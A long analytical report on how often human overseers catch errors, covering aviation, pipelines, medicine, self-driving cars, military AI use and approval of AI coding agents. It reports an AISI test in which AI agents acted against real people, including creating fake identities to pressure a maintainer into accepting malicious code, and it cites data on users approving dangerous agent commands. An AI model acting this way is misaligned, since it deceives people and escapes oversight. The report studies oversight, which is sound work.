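NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) found that in 31 of 37 airline accidents (84%), a crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues later cited the figure in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* as evidence that poor monitoring is a problem for aviation safety.

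The 37 accidents were not a random sample. The NTSB started with all 293 accidents that large US airlines had between 1978 and 1990, kept the 75 that it had investigated in depth, and then kept those in which it had blamed the crew at least in part. If one pilot made a serious mistake and the aircraft crashed, it's quite likely that the other pilot didn't catch it. The share looks very different with a wider denominator:

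| Accidents included | Number | Share with a known failure to monitor or challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated in depth, crew partly to blame | 37 | 84% |
| Investigated in depth | 75 | At least 41% |
| All | 293 | At least 11% |

The lower two figures are minimums because the NTSB didn't look for such failures in the other accidents. GAO used a wider group, 169 accidents at major airlines between 1983 and 1995. It judged that pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and that the crew hadn't used crew resource management correctly in about 15 of the 169 (9%).

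The 37 crews made 302 errors, and 70 of these were failures to catch someone else's error. First officers made 54 of the 70. Crews let 11 of 73 procedural errors pass (15%), but 28 of 51 bad tactical decisions (55%), such as continuing an unstable approach to the runway. According to the NTSB, a first officer can easily mention that the captain forgot to switch on a transponder, because the captain is plainly wrong. When a captain continues a landing that should be abandoned, nothing changes to give the first officer an obvious moment to object, and an objection may look like an attack on the captain's authority.

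This is plausible, but the investigators couldn't tell whether a silent first officer had noticed the mistake. The 84% therefore combines cases where the first officer didn't notice the mistake with cases where the first officer noticed it and kept quiet.

In the study's one useful comparison with ordinary flights, the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although pilots usually take turns and captains fly only about half the time. At face value, these figures mean a flight was at least four times as likely to end in one of these accidents when the captain was flying and the junior pilot was monitoring. But captains may take the harder flights, so the NTSB tried to allow for this by looking at the 15 accidents least likely to be biased in that way. The captain was flying in 13 of them. Chance alone would produce a split like that less than 1% of the time, but the NTSB declined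 to draw a conclusion. Captains also decide more slowly when they are flying, so deference may not be the whole reason.

### Who finds a pipeline leak

Pipeline companies have to tell the US regulator, PHMSA, who first identified a spill. In 2012 the engineering firm Kiefner & Associates studied these reports for PHMSA and found that the control room had identified about 17% of recent releases from pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids. Employees and contractors on the ground, or members of the public, were more likely to find them.

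*InsideClimate News* got an even lower figure the same year from about ten years of reports. Remote leak-detection systems had found 5% of spills, employees at the scene 62%, and the public 22%. The 5% and the earlier figure measure somewhat different things, since a controller can spot a leak without the leak-detection software.

Small spills account for much of this. A controller watches flow and pressure, and a valve dripping at a pumping station barely changes either. If a line carries 400,000 barrels a day and the software can detect only losses of 1% or more, even an alert controller would not see a leak of just under 4,000 barrels a day, though a technician on site might notice it at once.

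The reports also leave out some of the smallest spills. PHMSA's (2012) instructions to companies generally exempted maintenance spills of less than five barrels that stayed on company land, didn't pollute water and were cleaned up promptly. Workers on the spot presumably found nearly all of these, so the share of all spills that the control room found would be even lower.

The *InsideClimate News* figures suggest that control rooms often miss large leaks, which is more worrying than missing small ones. The remote systems found only about one in five spills of more than 42,000 gallons. Dripping valves can't explain the rest, because a large spill should show up on the instruments. Some may have leaked slowly for weeks, and passers-by may have reported others before the software detected them. Others may have resembled Marshall, where controllers had alarms for hours but an outside caller found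 the oil. To distinguish these cases, PHMSA would need to know when the first alarm sounded, when the controller closed the valves, and who found the oil.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription looks dangerous, and they usually dismiss the warning. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

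Nanji and colleagues went further in 2014 by asking whether the overrides were right. They counted 157,483 alerts from about two million outpatient prescriptions and had reviewers judge samples of the overrides against patients' records. The last column here multiplies their results together:

| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Overrides that were appropriate | Share of alerts that doctors wrongly overrode |
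|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 53% | 53% | About 25% |
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | About 6% |
| Adjustment for kidney function | 78% | 12% | About 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference and might waste effort on reducing the harmless allergy overrides.

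Allergy records contain many old entries that no longer matter, such as a childhood rash or an upset stomach, and a doctor who has discussed such an entry with the patient is right to dismiss the alert it triggers. Doctors usually can't tell by looking at a patient that their kidneys clear a drug too slowly, so an alert about kidney function is more likely to contain information the doctor doesn't have.

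Overriding a good alert can harm patients. In 2018, Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% of them appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, the inappropriate 18% accounted for more than half of the events. Some of the difference in rates may reflect sicker patients, and a reviewer who sees the whole record has more time than the doctor did, but the ignored warnings probably explain at least part of it.

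### Drivers with time to react

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had data from the cars themselves when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. By April 2024 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. It set aside about half, because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be off. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

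- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to deal with.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten. The drivers on the Swedish test track had about three seconds. A car travelling at 70 mph covers roughly 500 feet in five seconds, so many of the drivers in the 59 crashes could have braked gently. In most of the crashes that NHTSA analysed, the drivers braked or steered at the last moment or not at all.

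These figures don't give the probability that a driver supervising Autopilot will miss a hazard, because NHTSA examined crashes and not the times a driver saw a parked fire engine and braked in time. The crash records are also incomplete. Tesla mostly learned of a crash when an airbag or similar device deployed, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. The figures do show that lack of time wasn't the problem in at least 59 cases, but not whether those drivers were looking at their phones or, like some of those on the track, watching the road and waiting for the car to brake.

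NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets. In October 2025 it opened an investigation after collecting 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, some by driving through red lights. It set out to assess, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to step in. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation into how the system performs in glare, fog and dust. In crashes the agency had reviewed, the car gave no alert that its cameras were impaired until immediately before impact.

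These failures differ in kind from the 59. A better driver-monitoring camera might have helped a driver who had ten seconds and didn't look up, but it does much less for one who gets half a second's warning that the car can't detect its surroundings.

### When every car asks at once

Waymo's driverless cars can send requests to remote staff to confirm what they should do. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. The cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a confirmation request first. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply held up traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

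The company reported that its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, but not how many requests the cars made or how long they waited for answers, so nobody can use its account to work out how often the remote staff were too slow.

There's no sign that the staff were inattentive or lacked authority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. A fleet of 800 cars that each send one request an hour produces about 13 a minute, well within capacity. If a power cut makes each moving car send a request every ten minutes, the total rises to 80 a minute. The backlog grows until about 400 cars are stuck, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer. It then levels off because stopped cars don't send requests about new junctions.

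Every overseer in this example is quick and makes no mistakes. The arrangement fails because one event causes all the cars to need help at once, so a company that staffs for the average hour will have too few people when that happens. Hiring enough staff for the worst hour would be expensive, since most of them would be idle for the rest of the year. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That seems sensible, although it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, which the company had added out of caution.

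### A false intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard report, which circulated within the military.

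People had at least three chances to catch the mistake. The analyst either didn't check the chatbot's answer before writing it up or checked it badly. Torres (2026) wrote in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* that the analyst sent the report out without further verification. The people who received it could have asked where the claim came from, but it looked like any other intelligence report, and the military began planning an interception.

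The third check worked. According to CNN's account, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked into the report just before the planned operation, when aircraft were already in the air, and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this seems to be a misreading of CNN's sentence, in which the analyst is the person who put the report together.

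These officials evidently had enough authority to get the operation called off, and they had some time because planning a boarding takes a while. But *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that CNN's account leaves unclear exactly how the error was discovered. If officials always re-examine the evidence before a boarding, that step will probably catch the next mistake too, but if one of them just happened to doubt this report, the next mistake may go unnoticed.

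Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports circulate, how many are false, or how that compares with reports written without AI, so this case can't show that AI has made military intelligence less reliable. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. The reports would be hard to count because different parts of the military use different tools and, as Schuler notes, have no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

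In another case from the same war, a US missile struck an Iranian school in late February and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found two main failures: an analyst's note saying that the target was a school went unread, and military computer systems didn't communicate with each other. Keating reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams were presumably working in parallel, but that pace still left little time to look for an unread note.

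### Approving what an AI agent does

The data are much better for people who supervise AI agents at work. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

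A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Two users could each review 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and each reject 300. The first reads everything and rejects nine of the dangerous commands, along with 291 harmless ones that she didn't want. The second clicks almost at random and rejects one dangerous command and 299 harmless ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. When dangerous commands are rare, even a careful user approves most of what she sees, just as most alarms from a good detector are false when hazards are rare.

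A high approval rate is much stronger evidence of poor oversight when bad proposals are common. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system that made errors up to 10% of the time. If ten of every 100 targets were wrong and officers approved 97, they would approve at least seven wrong targets, even if all three rejections were correct.

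Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they seem to read at least some of what they are asked to approve. Many of these rejections probably express a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, because plans are longer and less frequent than requests to run a command, and people have opinions about them.

To find out whether users catch dangerous commands, somebody has to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that now replaces most of the requests, and it blocked 937 (89%). The company's figures imply this breakdown:

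| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Putting a tester behind auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because some commands look harmless to both software and people. Reliability analysts worry about this kind of dependence between overseers when they add a second one.

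The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, who predicts a similar decline but gives no data.

The 13.6% may not hold for real developers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and a real developer might have looked harder. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The comparison with auto mode also leaves out needless blocks. A filter that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode stopped in the experiment. Anthropic and Amazon both sell agents that are worth more when nobody has to approve each step, so it would be useful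 for an outside group to repeat the test. Even so, the figure for real developers would have to be several times higher for these approvals to be a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because the percentages are of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, an AI model did the grading, and people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

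Many users have arranged to see fewer requests or none. About half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. The 97% covers only the requests that someone had to answer, so it excludes the commands that these rules and settings let through.

People who stop approving each action may still be overseeing the work. In a study of its users published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is probably a better use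 of their attention for most programming, where they can undo a mistake, but it is a poor way to catch a command that deletes a production database, because the command may have finished before they interrupt.

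## Cases in which overseers did act

Most successful interventions probably go unrecorded. If a user stops an AI agent just before it deletes a database, for example, there is no accident to investigate. People who defend human oversight therefore tend to cite a few famous rescues. These are too few to show that overseers are reliable, but they show that overseers sometimes succeed and give some idea of what they need to do so.

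### The false missile warning

The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating suggests that people presumably want a human like Stanislav Petrov in charge instead.

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a Soviet control centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch" because a satellite appeared to have detected an American missile. Within minutes the system was reporting five missiles. Petrov had to judge whether the attack was real, and he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the satellite's false alarm.

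Stanislav Petrov had the authority to judge whether the alert was real, but he arguably broke his instructions in how he decided. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, no rule limited how long he could think. But under the protocol, he was supposed to go by the computer, which rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically, contrary to the claim sometimes made that he kept the alarm from his superiors. Petrov added his opinion that the alerts were false.

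He had about ten minutes. He knew the system unusually well because he spent most of his working time refining its software, which had gone into service the previous year, before it was fully ready. Briefings had taught him to expect a real attack to be massive, and five missiles seemed far too few. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks. Ground radar showed nothing, but that was weak evidence in the first few minutes because radar could detect missiles only well after launch.

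Petrov was far from certain whether the attack was real. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had been "only 50/50". At those odds, the right choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Dismissing a real attack would deprive Soviet leaders of several minutes of warning before the radars confirmed it, while confirming a false one might start a nuclear war. Most people outside the Soviet military would prefer the first mistake. But Petrov said he had no time to think about starting a world war and was only asking how far he could trust the computer.

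It's unclear how much depended on Petrov. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, argued in the same article that the leadership would have waited for the radars before retaliating. Petrov thought that nobody would have questioned him if he had reported an attack. He also believed that his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because they were all professional soldiers and he was the only one with a civilian education. If he was right about them, the safeguard depended on who was on duty. The army reprimanded Petrov for mistakes in the logbook, which did little to encourage the next officer to use his judgement.

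### The Hudson River landing

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

Sullenberger had been monitoring while the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, flew. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) records that he took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the checklist for a double engine failure five seconds later. Nobody contested his authority. The air traffic controller offered him runways at LaGuardia and Teterboro in New Jersey, and he eventually turned them all down, one with the single word "unable".

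Sullenberger might have had time to reach one of those runways, so investigators asked pilots to try it in a simulator. In 15 usable runs, the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, and eight of those runs ended in a safe landing. In another run, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the failure and choose a plan. That attempt failed, even though it used the runway pilots reached most often in the other runs. The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. A single delayed run is weak evidence, but Sullenberger had another good reason to choose the river. If he had turned back and then found he couldn't reach LaGuardia, he would have had nowhere else to land, and the direct route crossed Manhattan.

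Sullenberger had almost 20,000 hours of flying experience. Skiles had more than 15,000, but only 37 in this type of aircraft, because he had qualified on it two weeks earlier. His recent training seems to have helped. He recognised at once that the failure was one of a few with a procedure in the printed handbook, and he had the checklist out by the time Sullenberger asked for it. Bainbridge would probably have expected recent practice to matter this much.

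The checklist was a poor fit because Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, and this one happened at around 3,000. The pilots got through about a third of it. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines because no instrument could show him that they were too damaged to restart. Sullenberger had meanwhile started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine that generates electricity, well before he would have reached that step in the checklist.

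That step kept the flight computers in their normal mode, in which they prevent the aircraft from stalling. Over the last 200 feet, the aircraft flew 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall, though Sullenberger thought he was keeping to a safe speed. The low-speed warning didn't sound because warnings about the approaching ground took priority over it. So this rescue included a lapse in monitoring much like those in accident reports, and automation limited the damage. The pilots of Air France 447 had lost the same stall protection when their speed readings failed.

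The NTSB attributed the outcome mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". Visibility was good, the water was calm, and boats were close by to pick people up. The aircraft also happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, though this flight didn't require it. Even with the same flying, many people could have died if this had happened at night or far from the ferries.

### Defying an instruction at Fukushima

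Unlike Petrov and Sullenberger, who were both entitled to decide, Masao Yoshida kept pumping seawater into a reactor after he was told to stop. He ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which lost its normal cooling after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. By the following afternoon, his staff were preparing to pump seawater into the Unit 1 reactor with a fire engine.

*Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, by the plant's owner, TEPCO, describes what happened that evening. At about 6:05 p.m. staff heard by teleconference that the industry minister had ordered the seawater injection, and they started it at 7:04. At 7:25, TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reported that the office hadn't yet approved it. Headquarters consulted the plant and decided to suspend the injection, but Yoshida kept the water flowing.

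Headquarters was therefore waiting for approval of something a minister had already ordered. It's not clear that anyone in government wanted a halt. The Japan Times (2011) reported in May that the prime minister, Naoto Kan, denied that he or the government had ordered one. The liaison apparently expected to negotiate and thought the pause would be short.

Yoshida only pretended to follow the instruction. He told his workers to ignore the order he was about to give and then ordered them to stop, according to a December 2011 article in The Japan Times. This worked because the fire engine was at the plant, the workers followed him, and headquarters evidently had no quick way to check whether water was still going in. He also understood the danger and thought that stopping would make it worse. The manager of Claymore also controlled his own pumps, but he knew far less about the fire they were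 feeding, and he reportedly waited for permission while Piper Alpha burned.

The deception misled TEPCO, which announced that the injection had stopped for 55 minutes and learned otherwise only when it questioned Yoshida more than two months after the accident, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption*. In the meantime, people argued about who was to blame for a halt that never happened. One concern that night was that seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction. If it had, headquarters would have thought the pumps were off and might have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

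Yoshida's decision to keep pumping water probably helped less than his admirers suppose. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013) estimates that Unit 1 had gone about 14 hours without coolant before the emergency injection began. TEPCO admitted in The Japan Times (2013) that some of the water the fire engines then pumped ran into pipes that didn't lead to the reactor cores. The core melted anyway, so Yoshida's defiance didn't save the reactor. His decision still looks sensible, because another hour without water could hardly have helped.

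### A reviewer who refused an AI agent's code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

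The code could not enter the project without this maintainer's approval, so ignoring it would have kept it out as effectively as rejecting it. Because of this safe default, the maintainer had no deadline, unlike Petrov and Sullenberger. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also had a veto, but they mostly approved the dangerous command. They were working with an agent that had been useful to them all session, whereas the maintainer was dealing with strangers.

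AISI's own staff took longer to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July. They discovered it on 28 July, when a general security alert flagged data leaving one of the test machines through an anonymity network, and they shut down every run within an hour. They had ample authority to intervene, but nothing was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.

AISI warns against taking much reassurance from the refusal. In several cases, it says, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. That seems right, because an agent can approach hundreds of projects with little effort and needs only one maintainer who is tired or in a hurry. A successful attack might also never be discovered, since it is designed to go unnoticed.

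### How often flight crews cope

Airlines have better records of ordinary flights because trained observers audit crews at work. A 2013 review of flight-deck automation by the US aviation regulator (the FAA) and an industry group used data from 9,155 of these observed flights around the world. Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned. The review concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

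Crews faced malfunctions on about 1,800 of the 9,155 observed flights (20%). If even 1% of those 1,800 flights had crashed, there would have been 18 crashes, which observers could not have missed, so crews clearly cope with the great majority of malfunctions. But many malfunctions are minor, and a crew that reads a checklist after a backup pump fails hasn't prevented an accident. To find out how well pilots perform in critical moments, researchers would need to count only the malfunctions that would have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing. According to the FAA's review, data on such positive actions are rarely collected.

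The review is less reassuring about difficult failures, because pilots may struggle when no checklist exists or when one only partly applies, as on Flight 1549. More than 60% of the 26 accident reports it examined identified an error in flying the aircraft by hand.

The audits also show how safe landings can hide a weak safeguard. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon an unstable approach and go around for another attempt. The observers found that only 3% of crews on unstable approaches did this. Another 87% landed with everything within limits, and the remaining 10% landed safely but broke some limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway. Judged only by their landings, the flights of the 97% who didn't go around would all count as successes. Those crews may have had a reason to continue, since 98% of the go-arounds also exceeded some limit. Still, a crew that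 lands safely from an unstable approach learns that it can ignore the rule.

### Organisations with good safety records

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They watched people at work on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a Californian electricity company, rather than reading accident reports.

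Their best-known observation is that authority on an aircraft carrier shifts with conditions. The formal chain of command governs routine work, but when flight operations get busy, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, sometimes regardless of rank. In some emergencies the crew switches again, to roles that everyone has rehearsed. Dulac and colleagues noted that even the most junior sailors can halt a landing. If this description is accurate, Perrow was too pessimistic when he doubted that a system could be both centralised and decentralised, because a carrier can alternate between the two.

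Carriers also seem to reward people for halting operations. In a story that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe popularized among managers, a seaman on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony, so others deciding whether to admit a mistake would have seen him rewarded for doing so.

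Critics object that the researchers chose these organisations because they were successful. Even if every safe carrier lets junior sailors halt a landing, that tells us little about whether the rule makes carriers safe unless we know how many unsafe ones have it too. The safe ones might owe their record to constant practice or a very large budget. Scott Sagan made a related point about the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of false warnings and close calls in its history, even though it looked like a model of reliability because it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

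The field studies still show that a large organisation can give junior people the power to stop dangerous work and keep functioning, which some managers would doubt. To learn whether the same arrangement would make a refinery safer, researchers would have to compare refineries that have it with refineries that don't.

### What accident files leave out

Choosing organisations for their success is an example of selecting on the outcome, and studying only accidents is the same mistake in reverse. Here are two invented plants with equally bad accident files:

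| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Times an overseer had to step in | 1,000 | 20 |
| Successful interventions | 990 | 10 |
| Accidents | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents in which the overseer failed | 10 | 10 |
| Overseers' success rate | 99% | 50% |

An investigator who reads only the accident reports will find that the overseer failed in every case at both plants, and won't be able to tell that one plant's overseers are excellent while the other's do no better than a coin toss. Collecting only rescues would be just as misleading, because the overseer succeeded in every one.

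This weakens the case for pessimism where it relies on disasters, but much of that case rests on other evidence. When researchers plant the danger themselves, they know how many chances the overseer had to catch it. Evans and colleagues did this with radiologists, and Anthropic did it with its testers, so both could measure failure rates, though only for particular tasks.

Knowing how a case ended also distorts people's judgement of it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance. Readers who had been told that the British won put it at well over half. Other groups who were told that the Gurkhas had won, or that neither side had, also rated the outcome they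 had heard as more likely. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result made little difference.

In a second study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had.

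Hindsight bias can make overseers look more perceptive than they were, as well as more careless. Now that the warning is known to have come from sunlight reflecting off clouds, a report of five missiles looks like an obvious glitch, but Petrov thought the odds that it was real were even. A fairer way to judge a decision is to give experienced operators the file, with everything after the critical moment removed, and ask what they would do.

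### When most interventions succeed

Even a 99% success rate may not be good enough if the remaining 1% is catastrophic. If a missile-warning system produced one false alarm a year and the duty officer had a 99% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of at least one wrong judgement over 50 years would be about 40%. That is too high for the officer's judgement to be the only safeguard against nuclear war.

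The average may also overstate how well overseers perform when they are most needed, because they do best on the problems they see most often. Suppose a plant has 990 familiar upsets, of which its operators mishandle one, and 10 unfamiliar ones, of which they mishandle five. Their overall success rate is 99.4%, but they fail in half of the unfamiliar upsets, where their judgement matters most. If those upsets are also the most destructive, the average is a very poor measure of the risk.

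This reply is a good argument against depending on overseers alone, but a weaker one for removing them. A system that launched missiles automatically on a satellite warning would have launched them in September 1983, with no chance of correction. A better solution is to require confirmation from radar as well. If the radar is also wrong about 1% of false alarms, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one false alarm passes every check in 50 years drops from about 40% to 0.5%. Dvorkin thought the Soviet leadership already required this confirmation. If so, Petrov was one of two safeguards that night, and the other didn't depend on who was on shift.

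## Evidence on remedies and legal rules

An independent check such as radar makes a system less dependent on one overseer. Engineers and lawmakers have also tried remedies that aim to make the overseer more ready to respond, that act without the overseer, or that specify in advance who may act.

### Artificial threats in airport scanners

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the picture learn that it was artificial and check the bag again, and those who miss it get a message saying so.

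The best evidence that artificial threats could help airport screeners comes from a laboratory. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from becoming too cautious about reporting rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People then kept reporting at a sensible rate while targets were rare and they received no feedback. Airports don't quite do this, since they spread artificial threats thinly through a shift.

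Airport studies have mostly used the artificial images to measure screeners' performance. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of results and found that screeners caught fewer threats on long shifts with heavy baggage traffic. The decline on those shifts began within ten minutes. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) found that after computer-based training, screeners caught more artificial threats at work, including kinds they hadn't practised on. Neither study compared airports that use the images with airports that don't, so they provide little evidence on whether the images make screeners better at finding real bombs.

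The measurement is still valuable. If a screener sees 400 artificial threats and catches 320, the airport knows that the detection rate for such images is 80%, plus or minus about four percentage points. Most organisations that rely on an overseer have no such measurement, and Uber had nothing comparable for its test drivers. The detection rate can be misleading if screeners come to recognise the stock images, or if a real attacker hides a weapon more cleverly than the software does.

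### Practising surprises

Airline pilots train for failures, but they often know what is coming, as the Air France 447 crew did when they practised stalls. To test whether this matters, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator, sometimes as in routine training and sometimes without warning. The pilots handled the routine versions well and in similar ways, but when the same problems came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Pilots who weren't ready for a real emergency would therefore have passed a test that used only the routine versions.

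Unpredictable practice seems to help pilots handle surprises. Landman and colleagues (2018) had two small groups of pilots practise handling aircraft that had become hard to control. One group knew what to expect, while the other faced varied problems without warning. When the researchers later surprised both groups with a new problem, the second group did better.

What people practise also matters. In a 2014 study of 16 airline pilots, Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even in pilots who said they rarely used them. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge to fade, but on this evidence the loss of knowledge is the bigger worry. Extra simulator time is therefore probably better used for practising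 diagnosis than hand-flying.

These studies are small, and simulators can't show whether the benefit lasts until a real failure several years later. As with crew resource management, nobody has shown that surprise drills reduce accidents. They are still probably a better choice than predictable drills, which cost about the same.

### Acting without the overseer

Unlike training, a safe default doesn't rely on a person to act in time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a common design for process plants in which a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. A valve might need electricity to stay open, for example, so that it closes by itself if somebody cuts the cable. Automatic intervention is more ambitious because the machine has to detect the danger first.

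Automatic emergency braking has the best record of results. Jessica Cicchino (2017), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it:

| Equipment | Reduction in crashes into the car ahead | Reduction in such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Automatic braking at low speed | 43% | 45% |
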